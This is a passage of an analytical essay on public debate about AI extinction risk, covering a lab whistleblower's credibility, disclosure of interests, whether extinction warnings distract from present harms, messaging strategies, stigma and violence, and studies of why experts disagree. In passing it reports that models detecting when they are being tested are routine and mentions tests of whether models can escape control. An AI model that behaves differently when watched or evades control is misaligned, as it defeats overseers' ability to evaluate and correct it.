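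The calculation also changes when a listener hears only from the people who spoke. Suppose 1,000 researchers decide independently whether to resign in alarm, each with a 0.6 percent chance of resigning if the danger is real and a 0.3 percent chance if it isn't. The chance that at least one resigns is 99.8 percent if the danger is real and 95 percent if it isn't. News that somebody has quit is therefore almost no evidence that the danger is real, although a count of how many have quit would still be informative.

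The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a doubt that fits this framework better than most of the attacks on Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but describes him as someone who feared AI long before he joined a lab and then chose when to speak out. If so, Coxon might have issued the same warning whatever he saw at the lab, which makes the warning weak evidence of what he saw. This doubt would not affect his report of his colleagues' beliefs.

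Hubinger's reply is the best support for Coxon's account of the mood at Anthropic, because it doesn't depend on trusting Coxon. If Coxon misled Baier about the communications firm, that would be a reason to take his word less readily, but Hubinger, a senior colleague, has publicly confirmed this account. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires report doesn't challenge Coxon's claims about the risk.

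### Can anyone recognise a grandstander?

Coxon's critics also guessed at what he wanted. Tosi and Warmke, who define grandstanding partly by the speaker's wish to impress, think outsiders can often guess correctly. They admit that nobody can be certain of another person's motives, but they think a listener can draw on the speaker's character, history of moral talk, and tone, as well as the subject and what others have just said. They also think mild sanctions against grandstanders are sometimes appropriate.

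In *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, Flowerree and Satta think that people usually can't tell whether someone is grandstanding, even in context, and should by default avoid concluding that someone is.

A grandstander can't win admiration by announcing that she is admirable, so she says much the same things a sincere person would. Listeners are also more willing to believe something unflattering about an opponent than about an ally. Opponents follow different news and talk to different friends, so a remark that makes sense in one circle can seem inexplicable in another, and on social media both circles see it. In one of Flowerree and Satta's examples, Jim sees his brother-in-law Dan post that he is "disgusted by all the apathy" about the environment, and decides that Dan wants attention. Dan is actually upset because he has just read a series of articles predicting devastation.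 Coxon may have looked theatrical to some readers for a similar reason. He told Mills that models that can detect when they are being tested are "just a daily fact" of the work, but most of his audience had never encountered one.

The default has exceptions. A close friend may know enough to judge someone's motives. Consistent hypocrisy is sometimes enough evidence of vanity, although the hypocrisy then usually matters more. Sharing someone's politics may not help much. In another example, a supporter of Black Lives Matter wrongly dismisses a colleague's posts as performance because she doesn't know that the colleague also donates. Flowerree and Satta set politicians and preachers aside as special cases, and they don't think anyone has to take trolls at face value.

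In ordinary cases, the recommendation is to answer the reasons a person gives and to object only to conduct that everyone can see. Suppose an accelerationist says that a licensing law would crush small companies. A useful reply would point out that the law exempts them, if it does, rather than accuse him of being indifferent to human survival. If he keeps interrupting, his opponent can object to the interruptions. Motives also often make no difference to the harm people do. A million people who sign a petition for clean water probably hurt nobody, even if half of them only want to impress potential partners, but a million people who send abuse to a stranger do harm even if they are all sincere.

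For strangers on the internet, Flowerree and Satta have the better case. Most of the clues that Tosi and Warmke list can be gathered only by someone who has known the speaker for a long time, and the finding that readers overestimate the outrage in other people's posts suggests that tone is a poor guide. But Flowerree and Satta's argument is about grandstanding, which is hard to detect because it looks like sincere speech. Salaries, shares and grants leave records, so a critic can ask what a witness stands to gain without claiming to know why she spoke.

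### Labels and associates

The word "doomer" encourages people to judge a claim by who else is associated with it. It covers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic to work on making it safe. A good objection to one of them may not apply to the other. Even Marcus, who defends Coxon against attempts to "assassinate" his character, calls Coxon a "card-carrying member" of the doomer party.

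Labels are also easy to manipulate. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, connected both accounts to Build American AI, a sister organisation of the AI industry's main election fund. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, anyone who held "John Doomer" against people who fear AI was judging those people by an account linked to their opponents.

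Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, critics who put AI's present harms first, coined "TESCREAL" as an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should be a moral priority). They trace the movements' shared ideas to eugenics. Their account may help explain why rich people fund the pursuit of superhuman machines, but it can't show whether such machines would be dangerous. The label also groups people who want to stop AI with people who want to speed it up.

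Attacks on Coxon's links with effective altruism began within a day. Townhall reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, and lists the campaigners who reposted his thread in its first minutes. It also says Moskovitz pays for advocacy of strict AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic, so the same connection could suggest that Coxon meant to damage Anthropic or to promote it. The communications firm's client list is no better a guide to his motives. According to Asianet Newsable, it includes both Yudkowsky and Gebru, who agree about very little, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which hosted the event where Reich embarrassed Coxon over his shares.

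Associations do matter when someone cites the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it, because of the double counting that Fanciullo and Hill describe. If Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him all learned to fear AI from the same books and friends, their agreement deserves less weight, but that isn't a reason to ignore any of their arguments.

Documents can at least support an accusation that the industry is paying someone. Obsolete recounts Lorenz's discovery that marketing agencies were offering influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. An influencer who takes the money would express alarm whether or not she felt any, so her alarm is not evidence of a threat. China's progress may still be a threat, and an unpaid analyst could make the same case. Zeteo had less evidence when it asked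 sarcastically whether a worried Anthropic employee would really burn his shares, and campaigners who want to stigmatise all AI developers can question their motives without any documents.

Critics sometimes say that people who want a pause are serving China. They may mean that China would overtake the United States during an American pause, a forecast that deserves an answer about treaties, verification and how far behind China is. But if they mean that pause advocates are disloyal, they need evidence of payment or instructions from China. Coxon told Mills that colleagues sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about China. An opponent may think Coxon is naive about China, but naivety isn't evidence that he works for it.

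### What to disclose

If speakers state their interests at the start, listeners can weigh their testimony without having to uncover those interests themselves. The Associated Press disclosed its own in a 2024 story about Sam Altman's promise to give away most of his fortune, published in The Independent as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge*. AP tells readers that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and it names the funder of its philanthropy reporting in a note at the end. It presents both as ordinary facts, without apology or any hint of scandal.

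A similar norm for public argument about AI could cover four things. The last column applies it to Coxon, using facts others have reported.

| Interest | What to state | Coxon's version |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | AI companies, campaigns or agencies worked for in the past five years, and any agreement that limits what one can say | OpenAI, then four months at Anthropic |
| Shares | Which companies, the rough value, and any plan to sell or donate | None in Anthropic; some in OpenAI, value not disclosed |
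| Funding | Grants, fees and major donors | A $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022 |
| Publicity | Anyone who helped to plan or promote the statement | About ten people in a group chat; a communications firm, if Pirate Wires is right |

For shares, a range such as "between $100,000 and $1 million" would usually be enough, because listeners only need to know whether the holding is large enough to matter. The speaker should also say which position the interest favors if that isn't obvious. Coxon's OpenAI shares would gain value from hype and lose value from the ban he has suggested, so they aren't simple evidence of greed. Speakers should also disclose agreements to stay silent, because these suppress testimony. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million. Colleagues who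 signed such a clause may seem content only because it bars them from criticizing the company.

The same questions about financial interests have to go to everyone, including the professor with a grant from an AI company, the think tank with a chipmaker among its donors and the sceptic with a book to sell. Editors and debate hosts are best placed to insist on this, because they can ask each guest before the programme and read out the answers together. If someone leaves something out, the fair first step is to ask for a correction, since people can forget a small grant.

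Disclosure has drawbacks. It gives hostile readers material for the kind of attack Townhall made, and readers still don't know how much to discount the person's claims. It could also expose employees who would lose their jobs if they spoke under their own names. A journalist can protect such a source by privately confirming their position and shares, then telling readers that the source works at a leading lab and owns stock in it.

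## What do warnings of catastrophe do to an audience, and how strongly should they be put?

Disclosure helps listeners judge a speaker, but it doesn't help her predict how her words will affect people. A researcher who fears that AI could cause human extinction has to work out whether talking about it will take attention away from people AI already harms. If she does raise it, she also has to decide how bluntly to speak.

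### The distraction argument

Many critics who put present harms first think that talk of extinction does damage even when the speaker is sincere. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) uses the editorial as his main example of how not to discuss risk.

The argument has three premises: people and institutions have limited attention, talk of extinction uses some of it, and that attention would otherwise go to present harms such as biased hiring software. If all three are true, warnings of extinction leave present harms neglected.

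Attention is limited, but it is much less clear that warnings of extinction take it from present harms rather than from tax policy or football. A fall in present harms' share of the attention paid to AI isn't enough to show distraction, because the total may have grown. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. After a widely reported warning, it spends 25 hours on AI, including 10 on extinction. Present harms now get 60 percent of the committee's time on AI instead of 100 percent, but they get 15 hours instead of 10. If the committee had stayed at 10 hours and given 4 of them to extinction, present harms would also have had 60 percent, but only 6 hours.

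*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a more detailed version of this argument, in which powerful people cause most of the harm. In this version, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, and helps companies steer the public towards future risks. As a result, the argument goes, politicians write laws for machines that don't exist yet.

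### What headlines did to readers

Two political scientists in Zurich ran the main experimental test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

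Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The researchers tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. The adjusted *p*-values correct for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

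| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
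| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results looks like distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in the larger third study. The published figures for that study imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

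The test has a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Participants could give every danger a 10, but the distraction argument is about what happens when people have to choose between dangers. Participants also saw five headlines once and answered immediately. They had already lived through the extinction warnings of 2023, and showing them a few more headlines can't measure how a year of such coverage had affected them.

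In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a fair summary of the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false, but survey ratings cannot establish that.

### Money, searches and laws

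Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that institutions stopped addressing AI's present harms after the warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic AI risk.

They also cite continued funding and steady or growing public interest. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring. Copyright was a possible exception. Searches for it also rose over the period, but they tended to be lower when interest in extinction was high.

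None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. The Ford Foundation might have given $3 million, or Biden's order might have had stronger rules on hiring software. ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI at about the same time, which could have hidden a real loss. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer because it published the 2023 pause letter, though anyone can check the laws and grants.

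Critics can reply that Hoes and Gilardi tested online survey respondents rather than the ministers, editors and foundation directors who set agendas. The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. But bias and surveillance cross borders too, so this explains only part of the emphasis.

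Elites disagree about how seriously to take warnings of catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article itself argues that when wealthy people in the global North worry about extinction, they draw investment into the digital economy and overlook suffering elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment boom and the fear.

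The critics' reply is plausible and gives researchers a reason to study elites, but it isn't evidence that warnings distract them. Researchers could brief the staff of randomly chosen legislators on extinction, brief the staff of others on an unrelated subject, and compare how many hearings and bills on present harms each group produces over the following year. There is some evidence against the claim that warnings distract the public, but whether they distract governments will remain an open question until someone runs such a study.

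Price defends the warnings on other grounds, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the risk level of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a vast disaster with a tiny probability. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

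The rule shows that the *Nature* editors needed very strong evidence to dismiss the danger as fearmongering, and Price is right that they didn't have it. But the rule doesn't determine how the committee should divide its 25 hours. Present harms are already happening, so the case for spending some of that time on them doesn't depend on an argument about small probabilities.

### Two research communities

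Researchers who study the two kinds of harm rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) attribute this partly to the distraction argument and the other side's complaint that recommendations about "justice" are too vague for engineers to implement. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

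The researchers then mapped who had written papers with whom, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of co-authors between the two communities were also longer than they would be if authors were labeled at random. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of possible pairs of safety and ethics authors were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

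The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that a handful of people connect the two fields. The figure is still 86.4 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Nearly all of this concentration would therefore exist in any network of the same shape, because a few prolific authors connect everyone else.

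The divide is also less complete than the 83.1 percent suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were "mixed", meaning their work matched keywords from both fields. Because one keyword is enough, this doesn't necessarily mean they work across both fields, but it suggests that many researchers know some of the other field's vocabulary. Co-authorship also measures who works together, not who reads or respects whom. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists probably write few papers together too, without either group being accused of distracting from the other.

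### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that people who fear extinction do more harm by hiding that fear than by voicing it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and will notice that something is wrong if she mentions only small dangers while fearing a large one.

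Soares illustrates this with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, which more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to demand much stronger rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. In his view, politicians didn't expect people who feared extinction to ask for annual reports, so they took the bill for an attempt by big companies to burden small ones. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

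His own data are the endorsements for the book. He approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports that most famous people who got unexpected emails didn't answer, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some praised the book privately. The endorsements show that blunt language doesn't repel every serious reader. They are weak evidence about readers in general, because someone who found the book absurd probably wouldn't reply.

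By courage, Soares means what people say, not how rudely they say it. In the discussion below *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of a speaker who denies that the risk is tiny and tells her listener that AI is "your most likely cause of death". He disapproves when someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that even a very small chance would be worth attention. One commenter objected to his advice to treat the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask why she believes it. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. Another commenter, who doesn't share his confidence that everyone will die, liked the advice anyway, because a person can be just as direct in saying that the threat is real and society is doing too little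 about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience taken before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

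Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were not typical, and 93 percent of them already thought that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether a milder talk would have moved them as much. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own speech. Even if he did cause the rise in their estimates, that doesn't show the estimates became better informed. The newcomers grew more confident as well as more worried after listening to one side's advocate for about an hour, while the few people best placed to judge his arguments didn't become more worried.

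### The case for starting with jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, recommends nearly the opposite. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but think campaigners should hardly mention it to the public. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and increased only in August 2025, after news stories linking chatbots to suicides.

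An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

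This method is good at ranking messages but doesn't show whether any of them works. Someone who finds all 18 alarming still has to call one in every four the least compelling. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also pull down the whole theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. And people who choose a message in a survey may not go on to write to a senator. In the foundation's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

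The psychology is also less settled than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. After reading the extinction headlines in Zurich, people thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines should not have had this effect if reminders of death made people reject the message.

A bigger problem is that the people this strategy wins over may not go on to support broader safeguards. A voter who joins a campaign because she fears for her job may want retraining or a tax on automation, but she has no particular reason to support tests of whether a model can escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that once people care about AI at all, they will demand broader safeguards, but they didn't test whether this happens.

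Soares is right that campaigners should be honest about their reasons, however well another message polls. A campaigner who worries about both harm to teenagers and extinction can talk to parents about chatbots without misleading anyone. But if she cares only about extinction and chose the topic because it polled well, she is hiding her reasons from the people she wants to recruit, and an opponent who finds her private messages can easily use them against her.

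The two camps could both be right about effectiveness, because they have studied different audiences. Soares's evidence comes from people who read a book or listened for an hour, and Seismic's from people who glanced at a sentence. From autumn 2026, Soares's camp can cite Coxon's blunt posts, and Seismic's can cite the candidates who won on data centers. To compare the strategies properly, researchers would have to randomly assign similar audiences to a blunt talk, a cautious one or one about jobs. A month later they could check what each audience had understood, including the best objections, and whether anyone had acted.

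Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists best known for describing AI as a normal technology, worry less about how audiences react than about the laws that frightened governments might pass. If ministers believe a single uncontrolled system could end humanity, they will want to keep powerful AI in very few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave societies more fragile, because fewer people could study the technology or build defences against its misuse. They would rather make societies resilient to many kinds of failure.

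That is a good argument against one policy, but it is a good argument against warnings only if they often lead to that policy. The record so far is mixed, since SB 1047 called for reports and "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools. The argument also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor being right about AI. If a system could overpower every defence, resilience would not be enough, and a researcher who believed this but kept quiet to protect good policy would be withholding what legislators most needed to hear.

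### Should AI developers be stigmatised?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants moral pressure as well as warnings. He proposes that the public stigmatise people who try to build superhuman AI, so that the work becomes shameful, as some other legal occupations are. Stigma can spread faster than laws, which take years to pass and which companies can lobby against. It also threatens things that engineers and investors care about, such as the respect of their friends.

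Social pressure of this kind has worked before, for example against duelling. If Miller is right about the danger, embarrassing some well-paid engineers does little harm by comparison.

The strongest objection is that stigma may drive out the engineers who worry about safety. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers who worry about safety and 100 who don't. Stigma probably hurts the worried ones more, because they partly agree with it. If 40 of them resign and only 10 of the others do, the lab has lost a quarter of its engineers, which slows it down, but the share who worry about safety has dropped from 50 to 40 percent. This is an improvement only if the slowdown is worth more than the lost caution. A rival that recruits people who don't care what campaigners think may not slow down at all.

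Stigma also affects people the campaigners need, such as Evan Hubinger and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". An engineer whose neighbours already treat her as a criminal has less to gain by speaking up and more reason to spend time with colleagues who think those neighbours are foolish.

Stigma can also work whether or not the people using it are right. Accelerationists could use it against safety researchers, whom they already accuse of letting patients die. Once a group regards a kind of work as shameful, its members tend to hold that view as a moral conviction and may keep it after the evidence has changed. A narrower stigma would avoid much of this. For example, colleagues could shun an executive who conceals a serious safety incident. Nearly everyone in the argument agrees that he shouldn't do this, and he can avoid the shame by behaving better.

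### Rhetoric and violence

After Sam Altman's home was attacked in April 2026, people argued over whether those who speak of AI in apocalyptic terms share responsibility for such violence.

One argument for holding speakers responsible for violence that follows their warnings is that they can foresee it, even if they don't want it. If someone tells a large audience that a few named people are about to kill everyone's children, a listener may conclude that violence against those people is self-defence. The argument against holding speakers responsible is that a warning may be true. An engineer who reports that a dam is about to burst isn't to blame if a frightened resident assaults the dam's owner, and people downstream would be worse off if fear of such an assault had kept her quiet.

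Much depends on what the speaker said. The warning "I think there is a serious chance that superintelligent AI would kill us all" describes a danger. It can be mistaken, and opponents should answer it with evidence, because pointing to an attack doesn't refute it.

"This executive knows the danger and is gambling with our lives for money" blames a person. Such a claim can be true, and the public sometimes needs to hear it, but it requires evidence about what he knew and did, not just about AI in general. It is fairer to name a decision, such as releasing a model despite a failed test, than to call him a murderer. Blaming a person also gives an angry listener a target, which describing the danger doesn't.

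"Somebody should stop him, whatever it takes" invites violence while leaving the speaker room to deny it. Under the US Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish a speaker for advocating violence only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. People can reasonably hold one another to a stricter standard and refuse to share a platform with anyone who hints at violence.

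One attack is weak evidence that a message was reckless. If a warning reaches 100 million people and one in 50 million responds with violence, there will be two attackers, and the same would be true of an equally widely read exposé of a drug company. A rule that blamed speakers for what their most unstable readers do would silence nearly all serious public criticism. But anyone with an audience that large should expect such readers and write with them in mind.

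A writer can leave out home addresses and say what a frightened person can usefully do, such as contacting a legislator or joining a lawful protest. She can also explain why violence would fail even if the most pessimistic view of AI is right, which may persuade that person more than condemnation would. An attack on one executive would not remove the chips, the methods or the rival companies, and it would make governments and AI staff less willing to listen to anyone who wanted a slowdown.

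## What do the opponents disagree about, and can joint work narrow the gap?

Whether a warning of catastrophe is responsible or reckless depends largely on whether it is true, and the camps disagree about that. Their public exchanges seldom show which step of the argument divides them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify that step by comparing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two or three hours.

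### Taking recorded arguments apart

The researchers collected nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 and used language models to analyse them. The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then split each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, adding the guest's unstated assumptions. DeepSeek and Claude did each task independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of them supported by four to seven premises.

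The models sorted the premises into five types. Four match the familiar disagreements over causes, forecasts, values and definitions, and the fifth covers facts about the past or present. For example, when the AI scientist Yann LeCun argues that persuasive AI attacks are manageable, he relies on a forecast that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the attacker, and on a causal claim that an assistant will block such attacks the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

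Next, the models paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one, including arguments by people who had never met. They checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for contradictory premises and picked out the *root* conflicts, which don't depend on any other conflict.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their three root disagreements are whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

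Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, because Dalio thinks a change that benefits people on average can still be an emergency if it badly hurts some of them.

Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes the companion chatbot Replika, says talking to an AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but he thinks contact with real people is better, so in his view a lonely person who feels comforted by a machine is still missing something.

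The table shows how often each type of premise was the source of a conflict. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all premises in the arguments compared. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two figures would match. The percentages are for root conflicts, except the one for values in the relationships debate, which the researchers report for all conflicts.

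| Type of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Disagreements about causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root conflicts over extinction and more than four-fifths of those over jobs. This makes sense, since almost everyone wants humanity to survive and people to have a decent living. On extinction, pessimists expect a capable system to develop goals incompatible with human survival, and optimists reply that the engineers who design machines needn't give them a drive to dominate. On jobs, the sides mostly disagree about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones, as they have before.

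Disagreement about causes is the largest source of conflict even in the relationships debate, which Koçak and colleagues describe as different in kind because it is about what a good human connection is and whether an artificial one can count. AI companions already exist, so there is less to forecast. Values and definitions account for more of the disagreement than expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. The sample contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for values runs from 4.8 points below the expected share to 20.6 points above it.

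The topics differed more clearly in how often the two sides contradicted each other. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82 percent of the pairs on extinction, 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on relationships. On relationships, for example, someone who says chatbots ease loneliness and someone who says friends are better may both be right.

### What a podcast can't show

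One host chose the guests, and many are scientists or entrepreneurs. Illustrators, parents or trade unionists might disagree about values far more. The recordings also span eight years, so the method can compare a guest from 2018 with one from 2026 and count a difference in what they knew as a difference in what they believed.

The low share of factual conflicts may understate how much the speakers disagree about facts, because the models counted a conflict only when two premises made incompatible claims about the same thing. If one speaker lists jobs that machines destroyed and another lists jobs that machines created, they haven't contradicted each other, but they disagree about which facts matter.

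The results also depend heavily on the models' guesses about unstated premises. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and 42.5 percent of the value premises were unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. That is reassuring about the extraction, but it is harder to judge whether a particular conflict concerns causes or values. The researchers also acknowledge that they analysed only expressed reasoning, and people don't always say why they believe something.

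If guests hide their values, the comparison could miss a moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues answer that an earlier project, which put opponents in direct contact for two months, also traced the dispute mainly to disagreement about forecasts and causes.

### From Kahneman to AI

The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents jointly choose questions and methods that could settle or clarify their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed the name and the method because he found the usual academic exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder nearly useless. In his version, the opponents design a test together, state in advance what each expects, and publish the result jointly, usually with a neutral arbiter's help.

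Kahneman tried joint work with his own opponents. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, published experiments on why people judge that there are more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. The results partly supported each man, but the two still disagreed about what the results meant. In 2023 he and Matthew Killingsworth, again with Mellers, addressed their dispute about income and happiness. Kahneman had reported that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Killingsworth had reported that it keeps rising. When they reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, they found the plateau only among the least happy people.

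They could settle that question because the data already existed. Nobody has data on how often superintelligent machines destroy civilisations, so opponents in the AI dispute can only look for earlier events that both would treat as evidence. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, argues that this would still help outsiders see where the two sides disagree.

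### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a project in April and May 2023. In its forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions) had put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly moved either group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the 2023 project, which aimed to find out why the gap persisted.

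The organisers chose eleven people from the tournament for the sceptical group. All had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, explained themselves well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

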